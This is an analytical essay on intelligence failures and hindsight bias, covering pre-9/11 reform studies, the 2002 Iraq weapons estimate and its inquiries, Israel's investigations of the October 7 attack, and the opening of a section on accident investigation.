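Zegart gave the strongest reply to the charge of hindsight by looking for criticism made before the attacks. She found a dozen unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, with 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies. She then spent two years tracing what happened to each one. Officials took no action on 268 of them, or 79%, and fully carried out 35, while the other 37 fell in between.

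Zegart (2007) adds that most of the 35 recommendations only called for further study of the problem. About 84% of the 340 recommendations concerned four weaknesses: poor sharing of information, agencies that did not work together, badly set priorities, and too few human sources. The Joint Inquiry and the Commission later blamed the same four. The earlier studies were completed before the attacks, so hindsight did not shape their findings.

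This is strong evidence that officials knew the agencies were weak, but much weaker evidence that better agencies would have stopped the attacks. That is partly because people have been proposing to reorganise American intelligence since soon after Congress created the CIA in 1947, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004*. An investigator could therefore find ignored recommendations before almost any failure, and before most successes too. To show that the neglect of the 1990s was unusual, someone would have to trace the recommendations of a quieter decade in the same way.

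The four weaknesses are also very broad. Almost any intelligence failure involves information that did not reach someone or a priority that was too low, so the match with the later inquiries is less impressive than it sounds. Even an earlier study of the relevant subject could miss the particular danger. In 1996 a commission under Vice President Al Gore consulted experts inside and outside government about aviation security, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings.

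Carrying out a recommendation does not guarantee that it will work. Robert Mueller became director of the FBI a week before the attacks and had the money, the political support and good reason to modernise its computers. By February 2005, Zegart reports, the bureau had spent $170 million on an electronic case-file system that did not work.

Zegart's better argument for preventability is the number of chances the agencies had. She counts 11 missed by the CIA and 12 by the FBI, against the Commission's ten, so even the number depends on who is counting. Suppose that stronger agencies would have had a 5% chance of stopping the plot at each one. If the chances were independent, they would have stopped it about 69% of the time with 23 chances, and 40% of the time with ten:

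1 − 0.95²³ ≈ 0.69

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

But the chances were not independent. Many concerned the same two men, and an agency that overlooked them once was likely to overlook them again for the same reason. The true figure would therefore be lower, and nobody knows whether 5% is roughly right. The repetition does support Zegart's view of the cause, though. Different people failed to pass on information about the same visa for more than a year and a half, so the fault probably lies in how the agencies worked rather than in one officer's carelessness.

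Zegart writes that no one will ever know whether the attacks could have been prevented, but her case against the agencies does not depend on the attacks having been preventable. Weeks before the attacks, a classified internal review of the FBI's ability to fight terrorism gave all 56 of the bureau's field offices failing grades.

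## Iraq's missing weapons and the question of overcorrection

On 1 October 2002, just over a year after the 9/11 attacks, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and the searchers who followed the troops found almost nothing of the kind.

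The inquiries into Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War and 9/11 examined why officials missed a real danger, whereas the inquiries into Iraq had to explain a false alarm. One theory is that criticism for missing 9/11 made intelligence agencies too ready to see threats.

### What the agencies said and what Iraq had

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, during a debate about going to war. The intelligence agencies had never written an estimate devoted to that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. The agencies finished this one within weeks.

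The table compares the main judgments in the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to President Bush, summarises those findings.

| Subject | Estimate of October 2002 | Findings after the invasion |
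| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its programme and is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq has biological agents and mobile factories for making them | No evidence of stockpiles or mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq has resumed production and probably holds 100 to 500 metric tons | No substantial stockpiles or credible signs of new production |
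| Missiles | Some exceed the range the UN allows | Correct |

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, although they wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of its programmes. They had only moderate confidence in the nuclear judgment, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from it, calling the evidence inadequate.

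### What four inquiries blamed

The Senate committee and a British review under Lord Butler both reported in 2004. The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, followed in 2005. A British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which also examined the decision to go to war, reported in 2016.

All four inquiries criticised the agencies for claiming too much. The Senate committee found that the main conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting", according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Jervis's book on the Iranian and Iraqi failures reports that Butler's panel found that British intelligence used "likely" and "probable" interchangeably, while readers thought the words meant different odds.

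The Senate committee also blamed groupthink. Jervis objects that the term describes small, close-knit groups whose members avoid upsetting one another. Many of the Iraq analysts worked alone or in large, changing groups, and the agencies argued fiercely over some of the evidence. The committee probably meant only that everyone shared the same belief. But people often agree because the evidence is good, and Jervis suspects that agreement is just as common in successful estimates. The committee would have had to examine some successful estimates to show that agreement caused the error.

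The WMD Commission criticised the analysts' assumptions more carefully. Its members called hindsight an "occupational hazard" of such inquiries and did not fault the analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and failed to account for old stocks. They objected that the suspicion had hardened until analysts wanted proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Some analysts treated contrary evidence as a sign of better concealment. Almost nothing could have disproved the belief that Iraq had weapons, as with the belief that the Shah would crack down.

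### Curveball and the aluminium tubes

The commissioners' strongest criticisms concerned weak sources. Nearly everything the agencies believed about the mobile biological factories came from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the only American who had met him came away doubtful. More doubts surfaced after the estimate, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about them before he presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

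Calling Curveball a fabricator requires hindsight, but in 2002 anyone who checked could have seen that a major claim depended on one man whom the Americans had hardly questioned. The agencies also used information from a different source whom they already knew to be a fabricator, and it too got into Powell's speech. This second failure is even easier to judge, because using that information would have been wrong even if Iraq had had large stocks of weapons.

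The nuclear case relied heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies thought Iraq's use of intermediaries to buy the tubes pointed to a nuclear purpose. But UN resolutions also banned Iraq from importing such tubes for conventional weapons, and Iraq used front companies even for legitimate goods. The secrecy was about as likely under either explanation, so it was almost no help in deciding between them.

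The CIA's reading of the tubes was wrong but not absurd. The Army's experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were poor material for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. Even the Iraq Survey Group, which concluded that the tubes were for rockets, found some details that this did not explain. Just before the war, for example, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes for the same rockets.

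The agencies' agreement about the nuclear programme was also weaker than it looked. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave those reports little weight. According to Jervis, nobody drafting the estimate asked the department how Iraq could build a bomb without the tubes, although anyone could have raised the question in September 2002.

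### Less certain, but not reversed

Jervis agrees with many of these criticisms but not with the usual conclusion. He thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different answer. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough for a civil court but not for a criminal one.

The truth was also very hard to guess. Saddam apparently wanted to keep up the appearance of having weapons, to deter Iran and preserve his power at home, but he also wanted to persuade the UN to lift its sanctions. His scientists would not account for much of the missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. Jervis writes that nobody proposed anything close to this explanation before the war, not even the war's opponents or analysts in the Arab world. The agencies should still have considered that Iraq might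 have disarmed, but it is hard to blame them for finding it unlikely.

Invented numbers can illustrate what lower confidence would have meant. Suppose an analyst, relying only on Iraq's past behaviour, puts the chance that it has kept banned weapons at 75%, or odds of three to one. The analyst then receives new reports that seem ten times as likely if Iraq has weapons as if it does not. The odds rise to 30 to one, a chance of about 97%. If the reports turn out to be worthless, the chance falls back to 75%. Weapons are still likely, but the risk of being wrong is one in four instead of about one in thirty.

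The difference would have mattered most when UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no banned weapons programmes. Suppose the inspectors had a 50% chance of missing weapons that were there. Their failure to find any should then have lowered a 75% estimate that Iraq had weapons to 60%, but a 97% estimate only to 94%. An analyst who had trusted the bad reports and started at 97% would have seen little reason to reconsider.

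In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) finds it puzzling that neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the war. Butler's panel had also thought the lack of interest in the inspections "odd". The inspectors had time to follow up only half of the British leads, so they could not prove that Iraq had disarmed. Still, the failure to revise the estimates is one of the fairest criticisms of the agencies, because they had the new evidence before the invasion.

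Jervis's conclusion is weakest for the nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau judged the evidence inadequate at the time, and Jervis thinks the CIA might have said much the same if a different analyst had been in charge of assessing the tubes. Better analysis could therefore have removed the most alarming claim from the estimate. But the bureau did not always reason better than the other agencies, which had reached the wrong answer by relying on what seemed plausible. It did the same when it dismissed the African uranium story on the grounds that Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was bound to be caught.

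Jervis also thinks it implausible that the inquiries would have written the same reports if troops had found weapons. He considers the Senate committee the worst offender because it almost always equated reasonable inferences with those that proved correct. Chilcot's team denied relying on hindsight, but Jervis replies that the failure of the war was the reason for the inquiry. If Saddam had had active programmes, few people would have cared that the agencies were too certain or had exaggerated the reliability of their sources.

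He is probably right about that, but it does not excuse the methods. It suggests that agencies may use equally poor methods in cases that turn out well, which nobody investigates. The inquiries also overlooked some evidence. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. According to Jervis, the analysts gave this little attention, and the later inquiries did not examine why.

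### Political pressure

Many critics blamed the White House. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes the dispute between those who thought the agencies had exaggerated the threat and those who thought political pressure had made intelligence leaders exaggerate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) took the second view, calling the pressure in 2002 "unusually intense".

The WMD Commission found no evidence of such pressure, and every analyst denied that it had changed their judgments. Denials are weak evidence, since people may not admit to giving in, or even know that they did. Jervis offers better evidence by comparing cases. Foreign intelligence services also thought Iraq had active programmes, even in countries that opposed the war. The CIA reached its view of the tubes in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure. The agencies also kept denying that Saddam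 and al Qaeda were working together, although the administration repeatedly pressed them to find a connection.

Pressure may have mattered more later. Jervis suspects that by the end of 2002 analysts knew the war would happen whatever they wrote, and so stopped examining the evidence seriously. He admits this is conjecture, but it would explain why they did not revise their estimates.

Political leaders also exaggerated what the agencies had told them. Chilcot's team found that Prime Minister Tony Blair had overstated the intelligence and bypassed normal procedures, which more careful analysis would not have prevented.

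### Trading misses for false alarms

As in the example of the radio call signs, an agency that wants fewer misses has to accept more false alarms. To see how many more, suppose that it gives the evidence in each case a score. The scores for harmless cases follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0. The scores for real threats follow one with a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The agency raises the alarm whenever a score is above a threshold, *t*:

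Share of threats detected = 1 − Φ(*t* − 1)

Share of harmless cases that cause an alarm = 1 − Φ(*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| | Threats detected | Harmless cases that cause an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Threshold of 1.5, but threats have a mean score of 2 | 69% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold more than doubles detections but more than quadruples false alarms. If 50 of every 1,000 cases are real threats, the agency catches about 19 more of them and raises about 230 more false alarms. That is worth doing only if a miss does more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. People will probably find the added false alarms easy to accept after a surprise attack and far too many after an unnecessary war.

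In the last row, the agency has better information or analysis, so real threats look less like harmless cases. It detects as many threats as it would with the lower threshold, without extra false alarms.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, think intelligence agencies are caught in "accountability ping-pong". After a miss, critics attack an agency and it lowers its threshold for warning of a threat. This produces false alarms, which critics also attack, so the agency raises the threshold again. It never becomes more accurate because it gets no better at telling real threats from false alarms. They want agencies to score their forecasts and use the scores to test how they train staff and make judgments. They concede that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are or how much they could improve.

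The failures of 2001 and 2002 look like a clear example of overcorrection. Tetlock and Mellers note that people often blame the first on failing to connect the dots and the second on connecting too many. *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (Betts, 2007) also pairs the two. In discussing Iraq, Jervis notes Betts's warning that ordinary assumptions about other governments are usually right. Analysts who become more imaginative about every case may catch the rare exception but will also make more mistakes about ordinary cases.

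### Whether the dates fit

For the estimate to be an overcorrection for 9/11, the criticism must have come first and changed how analysts judged Iraq.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 1990 | The agencies expect no Iraqi nuclear weapon until the late 1990s |
| 1991 | They learn that Iraq's programme was far more advanced than they had thought |
| 1998 | UN inspections end |
| December 2000 | The agencies see no major steps to rebuild the nuclear programme |
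| March 2001 | Reports arrive that Iraq is seeking the aluminium tubes |
| September 2001 | Al Qaeda attacks the United States |
| October 2002 | The agencies issue the estimate on Iraq |
| December 2002 | The Joint Inquiry reports on 9/11 |
| July 2004 | The 9/11 Commission reports |

The analysts could not have been reacting to either 9/11 report, because both came out after the estimate. The slogan about connecting the dots is also a weak explanation. Senator Shelby's paper about connecting the dots came out with the Joint Inquiry's report, and according to the CIA's *Reflections on Readings*, the phrase "a failure to connect the dots" does not appear in the 9/11 Commission's report.

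The analysts could have been reacting to earlier criticism. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failure* (March 2002) blamed years of official threat assessments for leaving the country unprepared for 9/11. But its complaint that partisan agendas had pointed policymakers in the wrong direction was not a call for more warnings.

The agencies' caution about links between Saddam and al Qaeda also counts against the theory. If 9/11 had made analysts more willing to believe any threat, they should have been especially willing to believe reports that Saddam was working with the terrorists responsible, but they resisted that claim despite pressure to accept it.

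The surprise of 1991 is a better example of overcorrection. The WMD Commission concluded that it had a "major influence" on later assessments, and the National Intelligence Council observed that analysts in 2002 feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". Jervis also points to 1998, when a commission under Donald Rumsfeld faulted the agencies for assuming, in their estimates of foreign missile programmes, that countries could not adapt equipment bought for other purposes. Jervis thinks the agencies took this criticism to heart and that this contributed to their mistake about the tubes.

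But 1991 cannot be the whole explanation either. If it had simply lowered the analysts' threshold for raising a nuclear alarm, they would probably have raised one by 1998, when the inspections ended. They were still holding back in December 2000 and changed their minds only after learning about the tubes. The memory of 1991 probably made them more willing to accept bad evidence when it came.

Some of the overconfidence may not need a historical explanation. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. The general public has similar biases, so analysts might have made this kind of mistake about Iraq even if nobody had criticised them for missing a threat.

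Tetlock and Mellers give another example, in which the reform did come before the opposite error. After 9/11, reformers pressed the agencies to share more information, and critics faulted the CIA for staying off a shared computer network. In 2010 a soldier in Iraq secretly copied thousands of confidential documents from that network, and the CIA's decision then looked wise. But one leak cannot show that the agencies were sharing too much overall.

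The 9/11 attacks probably influenced what political leaders did with the estimate more than they influenced the estimate itself. Jervis writes that the attacks made both governments less willing to tolerate risk and more worried about unlikely disasters. A president who feels that way may go to war over a danger he would once have accepted, even if his analysts' estimate of it has not changed.

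## Israel's investigations of the October 7, 2023 attack

Twenty years after the invasion of Iraq, Israel's intelligence services made the opposite mistake and underestimated a real threat. At 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel. The army later counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the border fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

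The Israeli army had held a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack, known as "Jericho Wall", since May 2022. Before Pearl Harbor, the Americans had at most one message that pointed to the target. The surprise on October 7 is therefore much harder to attribute to noise.

### The army's probes and the Turgeman panel

The army investigated itself first, under Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, who had been chief of staff on the day of the attack. In February 2025 it presented four main reports, on its view of Hamas, its intelligence, the hours before the attack, and the collapse of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border. The investigators looked for operational lessons and did not examine politicians' decisions. They held no individual responsible, as Zitun notes in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

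The investigators found that Israel had wrongly assumed that Hamas did not want a large war and was not preparing for one. After an 11-day war in May 2021, the army thought it had badly damaged Hamas, while Hamas was encouraged that Israel had not launched a major ground operation. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that the investigators found no discussion of the question "what if we're wrong?"

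In its English summary, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*, the army says of the assumption that "in retrospect, this was a grave mistake". The qualifier "in retrospect" is fair, because Hamas had worked to encourage the assumption. The failure to discuss alternatives is easier to judge, since it would be visible in the minutes of meetings whether or not Hamas had attacked.

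The army's investigators wrote that nobody, even at the lowest level of intelligence, "saw or detected any sign of this event in advance". Yet Zitun also reports at least ten warning signs in the two years before the war. Both statements can be true if "this event" means an attack on that particular morning, but most readers would probably think the investigators meant that nobody had warned of anything similar, which is false.

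Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir replaced Halevi in March 2025 and appointed a panel of experts under a retired major general, Sami Turgeman, to assess the probes. The panel reviewed 25 of them. It rated ten thorough and five unsatisfactory, according to The Jewish Chronicle, and found that the other ten had established the facts without identifying what went wrong.

According to i24NEWS's *IDF review panel*, the Turgeman panel reported in November 2025 that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack, and that the reports from the final night could have led to a clear warning if analysts had read them properly. The panel blamed the General Staff, military intelligence, Southern Command, the Gaza Division, the air force and the navy.

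The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported on its own performance in March 2025. An American study, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), had already concluded that neither the Shin Bet nor the Mossad had collected much significant intelligence on Hamas's plans. Most of the debate has therefore been about how the army used the intelligence in its own files.

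### What happened to the plan

Accounts differ on when Israel obtained the plan. JNS gives 2022, while Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* gives 2018 for a general outline and May 2022 for a detailed version. The public broadcaster Kan dated the first intelligence to 2016 and 2017, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*. Felesteen's longer reprint of that article also mentions an update in 2019. These accounts probably describe successive versions of one plan.

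| Date | What happened | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–17 | Intelligence arrives about a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences | Al-Araby Al-Jadeed |
| 2018 | Israel obtains an outline, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learns of it | Ynet |
| May 2022 | The Gaza Division's intelligence staff circulate an analysis of the detailed version, with maps | Felesteen |
| 27 July 2022 | Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, head of the Operations Division, orders preparations for a war based on the plan, but nothing follows | Zitun |
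| November 2022 | Southern Command gives a large above-ground assault one page in a document of about 60, and calls it a "raid" | Ynet |
| January 2023 | Halevi visits Southern Command as the new chief of staff, and nobody briefs him on the plan | Ynet |

Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a guide for building up Hamas's forces, and that Hamas did not intend to carry it out soon. They had some reason to think so, because the General Staff considered Gaza's roughly 15,000 rockets the main danger, and the plan described a far larger ground attack than the army's own worst case. Zitun describes that worst case as about 70 attackers from two places, while Ynet describes it as several dozen at six to eight points.

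But the officers were judging the plan against a worst case that the plan itself suggested was too mild. They could have noticed this in 2022. Hamas was also training to take over Israeli communities and bases, which it had less reason to do if the plan was only a long-term goal.

According to Felesteen, the heads of Southern Command, military intelligence and operations saw the 2022 version but did not know about the earlier ones, so they treated it as a new document. Sources familiar with the later inquiry told Ynet that if commanders had known Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years, Southern Command might have asked for more troops and received them. Nobody can test that claim, and officers under investigation have an interest in making it. The incomplete file was still a fault, because a clerk could have attached the 2018 papers to the 2022 papers without predicting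 what Hamas would do.

Halevi's ignorance of the plan is stranger, because he had previously headed both military intelligence and Southern Command. He first heard of it about two weeks into the war. Nobody briefed him on it when he became chief of staff in January 2023, and interest in it had faded by then, but these facts explain only part of his ignorance. He could not ask about a document he had never heard of, so the fault lies mainly with the people who knew about it and with a handover that did not include it.

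### The warnings of "V" and the red teams

Two or three relatively junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence disagreed with their superiors and insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known publicly as "V", served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In late September or early October 2023, V emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers. Citing Hamas's training, V argued that the group already had forces that had practised the attack and would know what to do when ordered. "It is no longer a plan only on paper," V wrote. A lieutenant colonel replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

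V's argument was better than the lieutenant colonel's reply, regardless of what happened next, because V cited training that other people could check. The reply, at least as Hanauer and Connell quote it, gave no reason. But V did not predict a date, and "when the order comes" could have meant the following year.

Israel's reforms after the 1973 war, including the devil's advocate department, should have encouraged this sort of dissent, but they had little visible effect in 2023. The army's investigators found no systematic effort to challenge the prevailing view of Hamas. Hanauer and Connell write that Israeli intelligence had few processes that could credibly do so, which suggests that the devil's advocate department had lost much of its influence. They add that the Mossad and the Shin Bet provided little analysis of new threats from Gaza. Israel therefore still depended on one agency for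 this analysis, although it had several by then.

In the weeks before the attack, the army set up new "red teams" to question its assumptions, including the belief that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September, they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want an escalation, which largely matched the official view. This agreement does not prove that they did poor work, but it added little if they had not read V's emails and the 2018 version of the plan. They had until November to submit further conclusions.

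### The night of 6–7 October

The first signs appeared at about 9 p.m. on 6 October. Dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza, Hamas members went into tunnels, and there were preparations to fire rockets. The Shin Bet passed information to military intelligence in WhatsApp messages, but nobody escalated it properly. Officials informed the offices of Netanyahu and the defence minister during the night, but the two men's military secretaries did not wake them. The army sent no reinforcements to the border.

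Finkelman, who by then headed Southern Command, discussed the situation by phone at 3 a.m. In July 2022 he had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise in only two ways. Israel might mistake Hamas's preparations for a drill, or think Hamas was on alert because it feared an Israeli attack. According to Zitun, who cites the journalist Ronen Bergman, Finkelman made both mistakes in the 3 a.m. call. This is strong evidence against him because he set the standard himself, fourteen months before the attack. Still, both explanations could have been correct on some other night, and he may have remembered nights when they were.

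To judge the officers on duty, an inquiry would need to know how often the same signs had appeared without an attack. None of the published findings includes such a count. Invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose that the signs always appear before an attack. An officer who thinks there is a 30% chance of an attack within the year puts the chance on any one night at about 0.08%. If the signs also appear on one quiet night in 50, then:

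P(attack | signs) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.02) ≈ 0.04

The table repeats the calculation for a more sceptical officer and for signs that appear every week.

| Officer's estimate of an attack within the year | Signs appear on one quiet night in 50 | Signs appear on one quiet night in 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 4% | 0.6% |

Even the highest of these figures is too low to justify predicting an attack, but a 4% chance is a very good reason to wake the garrison for one night. The officer's earlier opinion of Jericho Wall matters as much as the signs do. An officer who believed V would have found the same SIM cards about ten times as alarming as one who thought the plan was imaginary. The dismissal of the plan in 2022 and 2023 therefore probably did more damage than any single decision made that night.

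The Turgeman panel found that "high-quality" information existed, but that leaves open how clear a warning the army could have issued. The term might mean that the reports were accurate, or that such reports rarely appeared except before an attack, and only the second would make them a strong warning. To check the second, the panel could have used logs from the previous two years to count the nights when dozens of SIM cards came on.

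Even that count would need care, because Israel learned during the war that Hamas had come close to launching the attack at least twice before. Zitun dates these occasions to the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 and Passover of 2023, while Ynet dates them to the Passover and Independence Day periods of 2022 and 2023. If similar signs appeared then, officers would have recorded them as false alarms, although they came from real preparations for an attack that Hamas postponed. Each postponement would have made the army less worried when the signs reappeared.

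### Whether the plan defeats the argument from noise

Hanauer and Connell think the warnings were clear enough. They contrast 9/11, when American agencies failed to connect separate pieces of intelligence, with October 7, when leaders were unwilling to see connections that analysts had already made for them. David Kahn's objection about Pearl Harbor, that no real signal identified the target, does not apply here because the plan described where and how Hamas would attack.

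In the email, V identified the plan and the training as signals before the attack, much as analysts would in the experiment that Kern and colleagues proposed. Ariel Levite's complaint that people can sort signals from noise only after the event therefore does not apply to the email either.

Wohlstetter's defenders can still fairly answer that the plan gave no date. Israel had held versions of it for at least five years without an attack. In 1973 it had also held Egypt's plan for crossing the Suez Canal, which was poor evidence of when Egypt would use it. Ynet reports that Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who wrote Jericho Wall, opposed carrying it out. He argued that Israel's response would devastate Gaza and cause Hamas to collapse, and the same reasoning could lead an Israeli analyst to think Hamas would not attempt the attack.

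V's email is also famous because the attack followed it. Other junior analysts may have written equally urgent warnings that year about Iran, Hezbollah (the Lebanese militia) or the West Bank, all of which Israel's leaders ranked above Gaza as threats. Ignoring V's email was reckless if it was one of two such warnings, but a commander could not have acted on two hundred. An inquiry could search the army's email system to count them.

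Some of the other evidence seems worse than it is. In the months before the attack, Southern Command had begun to study the plan more seriously, and people at one meeting suggested continuing "after the holidays". Offices often postpone work this way, and nobody at the meeting knew that the attack would come on one of those holidays.

The argument from noise is a good defence of officers who failed to predict an attack on 7 October, but a much weaker defence of the army's failure to prepare. A force that has its enemy's plan knows what to defend against, and can take the less demanding precautions even if it thinks an attack unlikely. Finkelman ordered preparations in July 2022, but the army did not carry them out. Southern Command's own worst-case scenario already assumed an attack without warning. It badly misjudged the size of such an attack, for which the enemy's plan was the best available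 evidence.

### Who investigates, and what they leave out

The army's own probes did not properly examine Jericho Wall, the most important document in the case. The Turgeman panel did not investigate it either, and both soldiers and politicians criticised the omission, according to The Jerusalem Post. Felesteen reports that the panel recommended a special team to examine the document, but the chief of staff's office refused. Ynet's *Between accountability and absurdity* adds that the panel delivered its conclusions on personal responsibility orally, and that the public has seen only a small part of its work.

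The defence minister, Israel Katz, then ordered his ministry's comptroller to review what the panel had left out. In December 2025, Zamir appointed a retired major general, Roni Numa, to investigate Jericho Wall, but said he did not want the army to "sink into endless investigations" (Fabian, in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*). Katz and Zamir later agreed that the comptroller could observe the investigation. Numa's mandate covers soldiers but not politicians, although Netanyahu had reportedly heard of the plan in 2018.

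Numa's panel has not published its conclusions. Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* reports that Oren Solomon, a former leader of one of the army's probes, complained in early October 2026 that ten months had passed without findings. He alleged that the army was protecting Zamir, a former head of Southern Command, and Gadi Eisenkot, who was chief of staff when the first version arrived and was now running for prime minister. Solomon offered no proof of that motive, but the officers in charge of investigating the plan had served in the army that mishandled it, which is a good reason for outsiders to do the work.

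Kan reported some of the panel's preliminary findings in July 2026. The panel thought the army had enough information but misinterpreted it, because the belief that Hamas was deterred had survived under three chiefs of staff. Numa said in public that Hamas's plans had been "placed at our doorstep" for nearly a decade (Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*). The phrase reflects some hindsight, since the documents from 2016 to 2018 were much vaguer than the 2022 version. He also criticised units that had believed speech-to-text software could replace people who understood Arabic and the culture, a criticism that would be fair even if Hamas had not attacked.

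The state comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, tried to conduct a broader investigation. Halevi had avoided giving him documents, but Zamir released them. In June 2026 the High Court ruled that Englman had exceeded his authority in four central inquiries into policy towards Hamas, the border defences, the handling of intelligence, and the conduct of political and security leaders. According to The Jerusalem Post, work on four other reports had to start again because people facing criticism had not had a proper chance to reply.

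That left a state commission of inquiry, the most powerful kind in Israel. It can compel witnesses to appear, and its recommendations can end careers. The president of the Supreme Court, Isaac Amit, would choose its members. Netanyahu has said that Amit is hostile to him and would stack the panel. He preferred a commission appointed by politicians, and in July 2026 his coalition passed the first reading of a bill to create one with six members, as Ettinger (2026) reports in *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*.

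Politicians who choose their own investigators have a conflict of interest, but a judge would not necessarily be hard on them. The Agranat Commission, led by the chief justice, cleared the defence minister and praised the prime minister.

Eisenkot promised a state commission before the election of 27 October 2026, but no bloc won a majority. Under existing law only a government can create such a commission, and Eisenkot had not yet formed one, so his allies proposed a new law (Levaton, in *Eisenkot bloc puts Oct. 7 probe on backburner*). Parliament approved the bill 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading on 25 November. The commission's five members would examine events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 (Karmel, in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*), a period that includes Eisenkot's own years as chief of staff.

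The bill still needed three more readings at the start of December. Netanyahu, now a caretaker prime minister, then offered to accept a state commission under "a mutually agreed-upon judge", as part of a unity government. The Times of Israel's *In U-turn, Netanyahu says he agrees to Oct. 7 state inquiry* describes this as the first time he had publicly agreed to such a commission in any form. Israel still had no commission, and Eisenkot had until 6 December, with a possible 14-day extension, to form a government.

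Critics of the government warn that evidence will be lost and testimony confused because of the delay (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). The research on hindsight supports the second worry. In the study of Nixon's trips, most people misremembered their own forecasts within six months, and more than three years have passed since the attack on Israel. Some officers also consulted lawyers before they spoke to the army's investigators. A commission will have to rely mainly on what people wrote before the attack, such as V's emails, Finkelman's order and the logs of quieter nights.

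## Accident investigation: asking why an action made sense at the time

Written records show what people knew before a disaster, but they rarely show why people acted as they did. The safety researchers David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker tell accident investigators to start from local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. If an action looks senseless, the investigator probably hasn't yet understood the situation.

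Investigators adopt the working assumption that an action made sense to the person at the time, mainly so that they keep asking questions after someone has written "human error" in the report. An action can make sense to the person taking it and still be wrong, as when a driver speeds because he is late.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds. An AWACS, a radar plane that tracks and directs other aircraft, was monitoring the area from Turkey. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's investigative office, gives enough detail to reconstruct much of the information each crew had.

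| | What they knew or expected | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-15 pilots | No other aircraft was supposed to enter the zone until fighters had searched it | Any word that the Black Hawks were already there |
| AWACS crew | The Black Hawks had taken off from the town of Zakhu and were flying east into the zone | A clear picture on their screens in the last two minutes |
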